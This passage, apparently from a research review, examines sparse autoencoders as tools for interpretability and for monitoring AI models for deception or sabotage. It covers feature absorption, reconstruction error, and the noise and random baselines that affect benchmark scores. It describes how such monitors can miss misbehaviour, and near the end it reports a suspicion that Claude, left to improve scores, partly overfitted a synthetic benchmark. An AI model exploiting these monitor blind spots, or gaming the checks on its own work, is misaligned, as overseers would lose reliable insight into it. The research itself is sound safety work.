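Chanin and colleagues prove the general case. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both concepts are present, p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the sparsity penalty on the two features is

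p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Any increase in δ therefore lowers the loss. The proof lets the combined direction grow longer than one, which most trainers forbid or penalise. Correcting for this, the penalty over the 1,000 texts falls from 300 to about 271 instead of 250, so full absorption still gives the lowest loss.

The researchers got the same result when they trained an SAE on synthetic data with the same frequencies. The SAE recovered all four true features when they were independent. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE's general feature did not fire wherever the specific one was present. Absorption was partial when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time. The general feature then still fired when both were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also showed absorption,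 because using one fewer feature on one input lets it use one more on another.

A proof that training has a unique solution would not rule out absorption. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) shows that a sparse dictionary is unique if it is efficient enough, where efficiency depends on the number of features and how many are active at once. In the phishing example, the dictionary with absorption has as many features as the one without it but never uses more than one at a time, so it is more efficient.

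### Measuring absorption across widths and L0

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues start, as the SAEBench test does, with words that the probe classifies correctly but that do not activate the main features for the letter. They then estimate how much zeroing each active feature would change the model's answer. A word counts as absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by a clear margin. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe correctly classifies as starting with that letter.

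This measure probably gives an underestimate, because it misses cases where two specific features jointly represent the letter or where the main feature fires only weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has already moved the information about the letter to the position where it will answer. The SAEBench version avoids this by measuring each feature's share of the probe's signal.

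Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, including ones they trained on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. The first-letter features missed many words at low L0 and raised more false alarms at high L0. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these figures as an optimum because the best value varied from letter to letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later favoured a much higher L0 of about 200. No SAE's best single feature matched the linear probe at any setting.

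A developer therefore can't remove absorption just by adjusting width and L0. A narrower dictionary has fewer specific features that could take over from a general one, but it also covers fewer rare concepts. A higher L0 reduces the pressure to activate few features, but the paraphrase experiments suggest it may make the weaker features less reliable.

### When splitting is harmless

Feature splitting does little harm to a detector if someone has identified all the resulting features. One Gemma Scope SAE had two features for words starting with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. A monitor can add their activations together or raise an alarm when either fires. The three base64 features also seemed to cover everything the single base64 feature had covered.

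Splits of this kind are fairly easy to find with labelled examples. Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split when an added feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances misses against false alarms. For L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01.

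This procedure can easily miss the gaps that absorption causes. Adding the "short" feature to the S detector would fix it for only that word, which hardly changes the average score, and any other common word may be a similar exception. In the phishing example, a developer could likewise combine the deception and phishing features, but would first have to learn that the deception feature doesn't activate on phishing emails. That takes labelled examples of many kinds of deception, including kinds that have their own feature.

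### How far Matryoshka SAEs help

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training the early portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the later features. Suppose the first portion contains the deception feature and the phishing feature comes later. On a phishing email, the first portion has an error of 1 if the deception feature fires and 2 if it doesn't, while the full dictionary has no error in either case. Since the loss adds up the errors of all the portions, it now favours a deception feature that fires on phishing emails, even though this takes one more active feature.

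Bussmann and colleagues trained such SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features in five nested portions and compared them with other types trained on the same 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly less accurately than BatchTopK SAEs, though at higher L0 the language model predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction. Training them took about 50 percent longer. In shorter runs, giving less weight to the small early portions of the dictionary brought text prediction back to the BatchTopK level but increased absorption, so some tradeoff seems unavoidable. On a small chess-playing model, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage, and above an L0 of about 150 they did slightly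 worse than other types.

Matryoshka training addresses only some of the problems with width. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it does not guarantee that the same useful features recur across training runs or sparsity levels. The protection against absorption also depends on a feature's place in the dictionary. More than half of the features in Bussmann and colleagues' SAE (34,816) are in the full dictionary but in none of its smaller portions. If a general feature and a more specific one are both in this group, the loss does nothing extra to keep the general feature firing.

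Early portions mostly hold broad, common concepts, so a feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour would probably end up in that last group. A general "sabotage" feature could then fail to activate on one form of sabotage, as it could in an ordinary SAE. First letters are among the most common properties of text, so a low absorption rate on them is weak evidence about concepts this rare.

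## Reconstruction error and what it leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction x̂ never exactly matches the activation x. The difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error, and any information in it is missing from the list of active features. If a language model represented deception along a direction that the SAE leaves entirely in the error, the model could use that direction constantly without any feature responding. Two standard scores measure the size of the error, but they don't show what it contains.

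### Explained variance and loss recovered

Explained variance compares the error with how much the activations vary in the first place:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Loss recovered measures the effect on the language model's predictions. Researchers run the model on the same text three times: unchanged, with reconstructions in place of one layer's activations, and with those activations set to zero. If the average prediction losses are L, L_SAE and L_zero, then

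loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

Suppose the loss is 2.0 nats per token in the unchanged model, 2.2 with reconstructions and 12.0 with the layer deleted. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/10, or 98 percent. But perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, rises from 7.4 to 9.0, an increase of 22 percent.

The score is high mainly because the baseline is so bad. With the layer deleted, this model does worse than uniform guessing, which would give a loss of 10.8 nats over 50,000 tokens. The same reconstructions would score 90 percent against a baseline with a loss of 4.0 nats.

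The GPT-4 SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) recovered 98.2 percent of the loss relative to deleting the activations. But with the SAE's reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training compute.

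The loss also depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the model gives 50 percent to the correct token, 40 percent to token A and 10 percent to token B, and inserting reconstructions swaps the figures for A and B. The loss stays the same, although the predictions have changed. Researchers therefore also report the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens before and after the insertion and is zero only if none of them changed. In this example it is about 0.42 nats.

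Loss recovered can even exceed 1. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With 64 active features, its reconstructions lowered the model's loss by 0.20, for a score of 1.03. For each token, their method picks the layer that matters most for predicting the next token, and their main experiments used the true next token to pick it. The choice of layer can therefore carry information about that token, which may explain part of the gain. A score above 1 also means that the reconstructions changed the model's predictions, which is a drawback for anyone studying the original model.

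### When one direction dominates the variance

Explained variance can be misleading when a few values are much larger than the rest. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on certain tokens, often the first in a text. These activations draw attention from other tokens and can be mostly independent of the text's content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction.

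Suppose that direction accounts for 99 percent of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30 percent of everything else leaves only 0.3 percent of the total unexplained, so it reports an explained variance of 99.7 percent. More generally, if the SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost exactly and w is that direction's share of the variance, then

unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

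This approximation was accurate to within 0.2 percent on nine models. In the most extreme case, Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan used narrow dictionaries and only 5 million tokens, so better-trained SAEs would probably leave less variance unexplained, but their explained variance would be inflated in the same way.

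Whether this affects a published dictionary depends largely on how its developers prepared the activations. Leaving out the dominant direction typically raises the unexplained share by only 2 to 5 percent in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but roughly doubles it in Gemma Scope 2. In Qwen Scope, the share rises about 99-fold on all tokens, but hardly at all when the roughly 0.8 percent of activations with extreme norms are excluded, as they were in training.

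The dominant direction also uses up features. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features active on tokens with massive activations were used to reconstruct it. These features differed between seeds, and ablating just one often made predictions much worse. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal hurt predictions most had no match in another run. This qualifies the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features matter little on average. An auditor who selects the most important features by ablation could end up mostly with features that would not appear under a different random seed.

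Delisle and Tan fix this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that another run also found rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. The error outside the dominant direction fell by up to 34 percent.

### Whether the errors are worse than random ones

Explained variance weights errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction, but some directions affect a language model's predictions much more than others. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with either SAE reconstructions or random points equally far from the original activations. He called the SAE errors pathological because, for SAEs on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to), reconstructions disturbed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points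 did, measured by KL divergence and loss.

Shrinkage did not explain the gap. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of just one token, so errors that build up over a text did not explain it either. For SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) replicated the result but attributed much of it to the choice of baseline. Random points lie equally in all directions, while GPT-2's activations vary far more along some directions than others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones and used the difference between two of them as the error direction. At layer 6, these errors disturbed predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same size. The effects were generally close at other layers too, but varied considerably.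 *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also reports that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes towards realistic activations than to changes in random directions.

SAE errors are therefore probably not unusually harmful for their size. The original worry remains, though, because at least part of the error lies in directions the model uses, where you would expect to find missing concepts.

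Some of the prediction loss that SAE reconstructions add is easy to remove. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs in the usual way, then for the last 25 million tokens added a KL term to the loss that penalized changes to the model's predictions. This removed 20 to 50 percent of the added prediction loss. Small adapters trained to compensate for the SAE's errors gave similar gains, and combining the two methods helped little more, so they probably correct the same error. Even a rank-2 adapter achieved more than half of the benefit.

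The repaired SAEs did better on some SAEBench tests and worse on others, so more accurate predictions did not reliably mean better features. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) similarly found almost no correlation (−0.11 to 0.03) between the unexplained share of variance and errors in predicting what several features do together, across six SAEs on the same part of Gemma-3 1B.

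### What the error contains

If an SAE lacks a feature for some direction, its error is easy to predict. Suppose a dictionary has a French feature along (1, 0) but no medicine feature along (0, 1). The SAE reconstructs the activation (3, 4) as (3, 0), leaving an error of (0, 4). A matrix that keeps only the activation's second coordinate predicts the error exactly on any text.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted such a matrix for published Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 SAEs, using 150,000 activations to fit it and another 97,000 to test it. Depending on the SAE, it predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, so a good part of the error may consist of directions that the SAE has not learned. Larger and smaller SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens.

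The rest, which they call nonlinear error, seems to be different:

- In the middle layers, its size stayed roughly constant as the dictionary got wider at a fixed L0.
- A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of it unexplained, compared with 54 percent for an SAE trained on the linear part. Its features were also somewhat harder to interpret.
- A stronger encoder reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

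Engels and colleagues suspect that this part of the reconstruction error contains few features that a wider SAE could still learn. It damages the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* already contained signs of such a limit. Its curves of error against width fit better when the formula included a constant error term that doesn't shrink as width grows. The formula fitted to GPT-4 implies that an SAE of unlimited width would still leave about 20 percent of the variance unexplained at k = 32, and 18 percent at k = 128. This extrapolates far beyond the SAEs anyone had trained, but it suggests width alone won't eliminate the error.

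The linear part of the error depends on the training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares Gemma Scope with SAEs trained on clinical text, all for Gemma-2-9B. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. A developer worried about sabotage by coding agents could train an SAE on agent transcripts. This might recover some missing directions, but probably not whatever is in the nonlinear part of the error.

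Researchers who trace a model's computation through its features often keep the reconstruction error as a separate term so that the model's predictions don't get worse. But part of their explanation then depends on a vector that nobody has interpreted.

### A certificate for the model's predictions

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask whether reconstructions preserve enough of a model's predictions to support a mathematical guarantee about the original model. They first list every feature that is active anywhere in a calibration sample of 2.24 million tokens, and call this list the pool. On separate texts, they then measure three quantities:

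- The proxy risk is the average loss when the model runs on reconstructions that use only features from the pool.
- The reconstruction-loss gap is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with unrestricted reconstructions.
- The mismatch rate, η, is the share of texts on which the SAE activates a feature that is not in the pool.

With 95 percent confidence, the original model's average loss on new text of the same kind is at most

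proxy risk + reconstruction-loss gap + Δη + a margin for sampling error

where Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. The original loss can exceed the loss with unrestricted reconstructions by no more than the gap. Restricting the SAE to the pool changes nothing on texts that only need features from the pool, and changes the loss by at most Δ on the others. To keep Δ finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the model's predictions with a uniform guess, which makes Δ about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

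They call the bound non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from uniform guessing. With 10,000 test texts, the results in bits per token were:

| Model and layer | Original loss | Loss with reconstructions | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 17.0 |

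A stricter version of the bound, which allows for every possible pool of the same size, became non-vacuous after about 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 texts respectively.

In Llama, the result depended heavily on the layer. The third column below shows the value the bound would approach with unlimited test data, and the last column shows how often the original and reconstructed models had the same most likely next token.

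| Llama-3-8B layer | Reconstruction-loss gap | Limit of the bound | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.4 | 26.3 | 1% |
| 8 | 9.9 | 25.2 | 0% |
| 12 | 6.8 | 19.3 | 15% |
| 16 | 5.4 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 36% |
| 24 | 2.6 | 10.7 | 47% |
| 28 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 67% |

No amount of test data would bring the bound at layers 4 to 16 below the 16.97 bits that uniform guessing gives. Errors at the early layers started larger and grew more as they passed through the rest of the model. In GPT-2 Small, the layer made little difference.

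The Llama figures probably overstate the damage these SAEs do in normal use, because the Llama SAE was trained with 192 active features but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed only 64, to match the other models. With 128 active features, the stricter bound at layer 30 became non-vacuous after about 1,000 texts instead of 5,000.

### How much damage the certificate allows

A developer can bound the original model's loss without an SAE. Measuring Llama's loss directly on the same 10,000 texts gives a bound of 5.5 bits. The 7.9-bit bound is useful only as a test of the SAE, and that test is easy to pass.

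When reconstructions raise the loss on nearly every text, the proxy risk is about the original loss plus the gap, so the bound is roughly the original loss plus twice the gap. For Llama, the bound would reach the level of uniform guessing at a gap of 5.8 bits per token, assuming the pool missed nothing and the test sample was very large.

An SAE can pass this test and still change much of what the model does. At layer 20 of Llama, the bound is non-vacuous with enough data, yet the reconstructions change the most likely next token 64 percent of the time. Even at layer 30, they change it 33 percent of the time. In Gemma-2B, inserting the reconstructions lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, from 54.7 to 45.5 percent.

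The reconstruction-loss gap is an average over ordinary text, so poor reconstruction of rare misbehaviour hardly affects it. If the misbehaviour occurs in one text in 100,000, and the reconstructions fail there as badly as possible, changing the loss by 17 bits, the gap rises by only 0.00017 bits.

An experiment by Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal shows how little rare features contribute to the average. They removed about 17,000 features from Llama's pool, all of those active on fewer than 50 of the 2.24 million calibration tokens. The proxy risk changed by only 0.0001 bits, although 89 percent of the test texts activated at least one of these features. If the SAE had a feature for sabotage, it could easily have been among those removed.

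The bound became vacuous in this experiment because the term Δη treats every missing feature as a worst case. But Δη covers only features in the dictionary, so a concept for which the SAE never learned a feature cannot count as a mismatch, however important it is.

The guarantee also applies only to text like the test sample, which was 32-token passages of English web text. It would not cover an AI agent working through a long codebase.

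Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly exclude the meaning and causal role of individual features. In the French medical example, both decompositions of (3, 4) would preserve the model's predictions equally well. A dictionary can also reconstruct well when its features are wrong throughout. In a synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a BatchTopK SAE with a good reconstruction score recovered only 3 of 3,200 true features. A correct dictionary can reconstruct worse than a wrong one when L0 is too low.

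## Benchmark scores, random baselines and synthetic tests

Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE's features are right, so researchers also score SAEs on tasks that use individual features. These scores can support a safety claim only if a bad SAE would score poorly. One way to check this is to replace part of the SAE, or the language model it was trained on, with random numbers and see how far the scores fall. Another is to train SAEs on synthetic data whose true features are known.

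### The SAEBench evaluations

Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Two of its eight evaluations are loss recovered and absorption. The other six are:

- Automated interpretability: a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts do. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.
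- Sparse probing: a classifier that sees only the one feature (or the few) most relevant to a labelled property, such as a person's profession, tries to detect that property.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): a classifier for profession has wrongly learned to rely on gender, and the score is how much removing the gender features repairs it.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): the score is how much more the removal of one category's features harms the classifier for that category than the classifiers for others.
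- RAVEL: an edit to the features should change one fact, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan, and leave related facts alone, such as the language people speak there.
- Unlearning: suppressing features linked to hazardous biology should lower the model's accuracy on biology questions but not on other subjects.

Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve other scores. At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight evaluations. Widening the dictionary improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every SAE type, but SCR scores fell for most types other than Matryoshka. As an extreme case, Karvonen and colleagues describe an SAE of unlimited width that gives every possible activation its own feature. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 but provide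 no insight into the model.

The evaluations that need labelled data cover only a small part of any dictionary. Most concern professions, product reviews, news topics or facts about cities, and none tests for deception or sabotage.

### How much of a difference is noise

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the evaluations five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The last column shows how large the gap between two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, to be significant at the 95 percent level.

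| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Retraining the SAE adds more noise. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the versions by clearly more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including single-feature probing, a different version scored best with each seed. A developer who trains each version once and picks the one with the best score may choose one that scored best only because of its seed.

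The problem is worse for SCR and TPP. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for synthetic data. At the usual setting, its SCR score was lower than those of 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and TPP scores did not correlate with how well the learned directions matched the true ones. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, advises against using either score. SCR and TPP are two of the five evaluations on which Matryoshka SAEs scored best. The most reliable evaluation was a version of sparse probing with 113 classification tasks instead of 5.

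### SAEs with random parts

A score can be stable and still fail to measure whether training found meaningful features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three frozen baselines, which are SAEs that keep one part at or near random values throughout training:

- The frozen decoder has fixed random directions, and training adjusts only the encoder and the biases.
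- The frozen encoder has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the decoder and the level at which each feature activates.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They report results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. They conclude that current evaluations cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and stress that they are criticizing the evaluations, not judging SAEs themselves.

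The baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly on RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on RAVEL but was well behind on probing with five features. The interpretability score is probably also from the soft-frozen decoder, because the paper's main text reports 0.88 for that decoder. No single baseline came close to the trained SAE on every metric.

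The frozen decoder that scored 0.69 is also only partly random. Its directions come from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they already contain information about the language model. With uniformly drawn directions, its single-feature probing score was 0.67.

The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-feature probing and RAVEL, across both models and two types of SAE. With three seeds each, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance, so the other 19 comparisons do not show that the SAEs were equally good.

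### Scores that ignore half of the SAE

Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, swapping directions among its features. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores did not change, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The first two scores depend only on when features fire, which the encoder determines.

The frozen decoder's probing score therefore comes from an encoder that was still trained. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for probing, and its gap to the trained SAE is larger, at 0.08 with one feature and 0.12 with five. The frozen encoder's features were also much harder to describe. Only about 30 percent had interpretability scores above 0.7, on a scale where guessing would give 0.5.

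Chanin does not answer Korznikov and colleagues directly, but the audit includes an SAE with random weights throughout, adjusted to have the same L0 as the trained one:

| | Trained | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, five features | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.70 | 0.29 |

These evaluations can clearly distinguish a trained SAE from an entirely random one. That is compatible with the frozen-baseline results, because each frozen SAE still learns roughly half of its weights. But an accuracy of 0.74 is high for random features. Among thousands of random directions, a few will partly separate almost any two groups of texts, and sparse probing selects those. A probing score of 0.86 should therefore be compared with 0.74, not with the 0.5 expected from chance.

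RAVEL needs a similar check, because its score averages how often an edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged. An edit that does nothing can therefore score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, every SAE Korznikov and colleagues tested scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet its RAVEL score was 0.485, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The scores at these layers probably differ so little because hardly any edits worked, even with trained features.

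### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

On layer 12 of Gemma, where edits did work, the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder's directions cannot be meaningful. It starts from 73,728 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and the chance that any of them has a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given true direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

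This rules out a close match but leaves room for a useful partial one. A direction d of length one that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point d₀ can be written as

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where u is a direction of length one perpendicular to d₀. Training can choose u freely, and u accounts for 0.6², or 36 percent, of the squared length. If u is the direction of a concept, the feature ends up with a cosine of 0.6 to that concept. The best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09. The encoder has no such limit, so the feature can also learn to fire at the right times.

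The researchers also varied how far the directions could move. The first row below is the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, which is the right comparison for the soft-frozen decoders because they also started with uniformly random directions.

| Minimum cosine with the starting direction | Squared length free to change | Explained variance | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
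| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 10 percent. You would expect this if the soft-frozen decoder learns real directions but also keeps a large random component. Its success is therefore poor evidence that random features work as well as learned ones.

The result still reveals a weakness in RAVEL, because a feature can apparently get a top score even if most of its direction is random. If a developer steers with such a feature, the random part also changes the activations, and RAVEL would detect the side effects only if they altered one of the facts it checks.

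Ordinary SAEs may also stay close to their starting points early in training. In a fully trained JumpReLU SAE, decoder directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their random starting points after 10 percent of training. Explained variance had already reached 0.82 by then, and its final value was 0.86. This supports the earlier suspicion that two runs from the same starting weights agree partly because their features have not moved far.

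### SAEs trained on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features fired.

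Trained and random versions of the larger models had similar scores, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred. Descriptions of the resulting features did little better than chance, so scoring well on the test requires some regularity in the activations.

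A random network can supply that regularity because it still processes the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE can learn a feature for the word "river", and the description "fires on the word river" will predict the feature's activity very well. Features from the random models mostly fired on one or a few distinct tokens. In the trained models, but not in the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as you would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing against random models and measuring how abstract features are.

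A high interpretability score therefore shows that the label predicts when the feature fires, but little about what the model has learned. For example, a feature labelled "deception" that fires on the words "lie", "deceive" and "trick" could score very well. An SAE trained on a random network could contain the same feature, even though that network cannot deceive anyone. A monitor that relied on this feature would miss a model that misleads a user without mentioning deception.

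### Recovery of known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs can recover true features from synthetic activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Their SAEs had 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, matching the synthetic data. They counted a true feature as recovered if at least one learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

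When all the true features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. In a more realistic version of the test, the most common features fired on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent.

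The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. If an SAE recovers exactly the most frequent 8 percent of features in this data, it misses every feature that fires less often than about once in 35 activations. For TopK's 43 percent, the cutoff would be about once in 1,100.

This data is unusually hard in one respect, because it has so many directions in so few dimensions that a typical true feature has a cosine of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose about 0.15 for SynthSAEBench, their estimate for a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

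The failures may also stem more from how these SAEs were trained than from their design. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in applying its limit on active features across a whole batch, and that alone seems unlikely to reduce recovery from nearly everything to nearly nothing. Korznikov and colleagues found no comparable advantage for TopK on real activations, where its frozen versions also stayed competitive.

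### SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench adds several complications that make real activations difficult. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of them are arranged in 128 trees. Within a tree, a feature can fire only if its parent does, like "golden retriever" under "dog", and features with the same parent never fire together. Features are also correlated across the whole dictionary, and an average of 34 are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately gave the SAEs only 4,096 features, too few to cover all the true ones.

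They trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each:

| Type | Reconstruction | Recovery of true features |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | Best | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Poor | Poor |

Matching pursuit SAEs seem to get their low error partly from accidental overlaps between true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the true features less well.

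The Matryoshka SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88 when each learned feature was used to detect the closest true feature. Linear probes reached 0.97. At higher L0, features missed fewer cases but produced more false alarms, as in the first-letter experiments.

Korznikov and colleagues tested their own four SAEs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. TopK was best at both reconstruction and recovery, and Matryoshka was worst at both. They used different training settings and a slightly different measure of recovery. The results are so sensitive to the setup that one poor synthetic score is weak evidence against a whole type of SAE.

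### Why failure counts for more than success

SAEs rely on the assumption that each concept is a single direction, which is true by construction in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum standard. If a well-trained SAE can't find the true features in the benchmark, there is little reason to expect it to find them in a language model, which may also have curved concepts and other structure that nobody has thought to simulate. An SAE that succeeds on the benchmark might still fail on a real model because of that structure.

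*Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes how Chanin told the AI model Claude to improve the benchmark scores and left it to run experiments. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, which matched the linear probes. One change, taken from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning, has the encoder correct its first estimate in a few further steps. The earlier limit of 0.88 evidently came from the SAE designs rather than the task.

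The improvements have not clearly carried over to language models. The new encoder seemed to break there at the setting that had worked on synthetic data. At a weaker setting, Chanin could not tell its effect from noise. Chanin suspects Claude partly fitted its changes to this synthetic model. SAEBench scores are so noisy that properly checking one change on a language model can cost more than $1,000 in computing.

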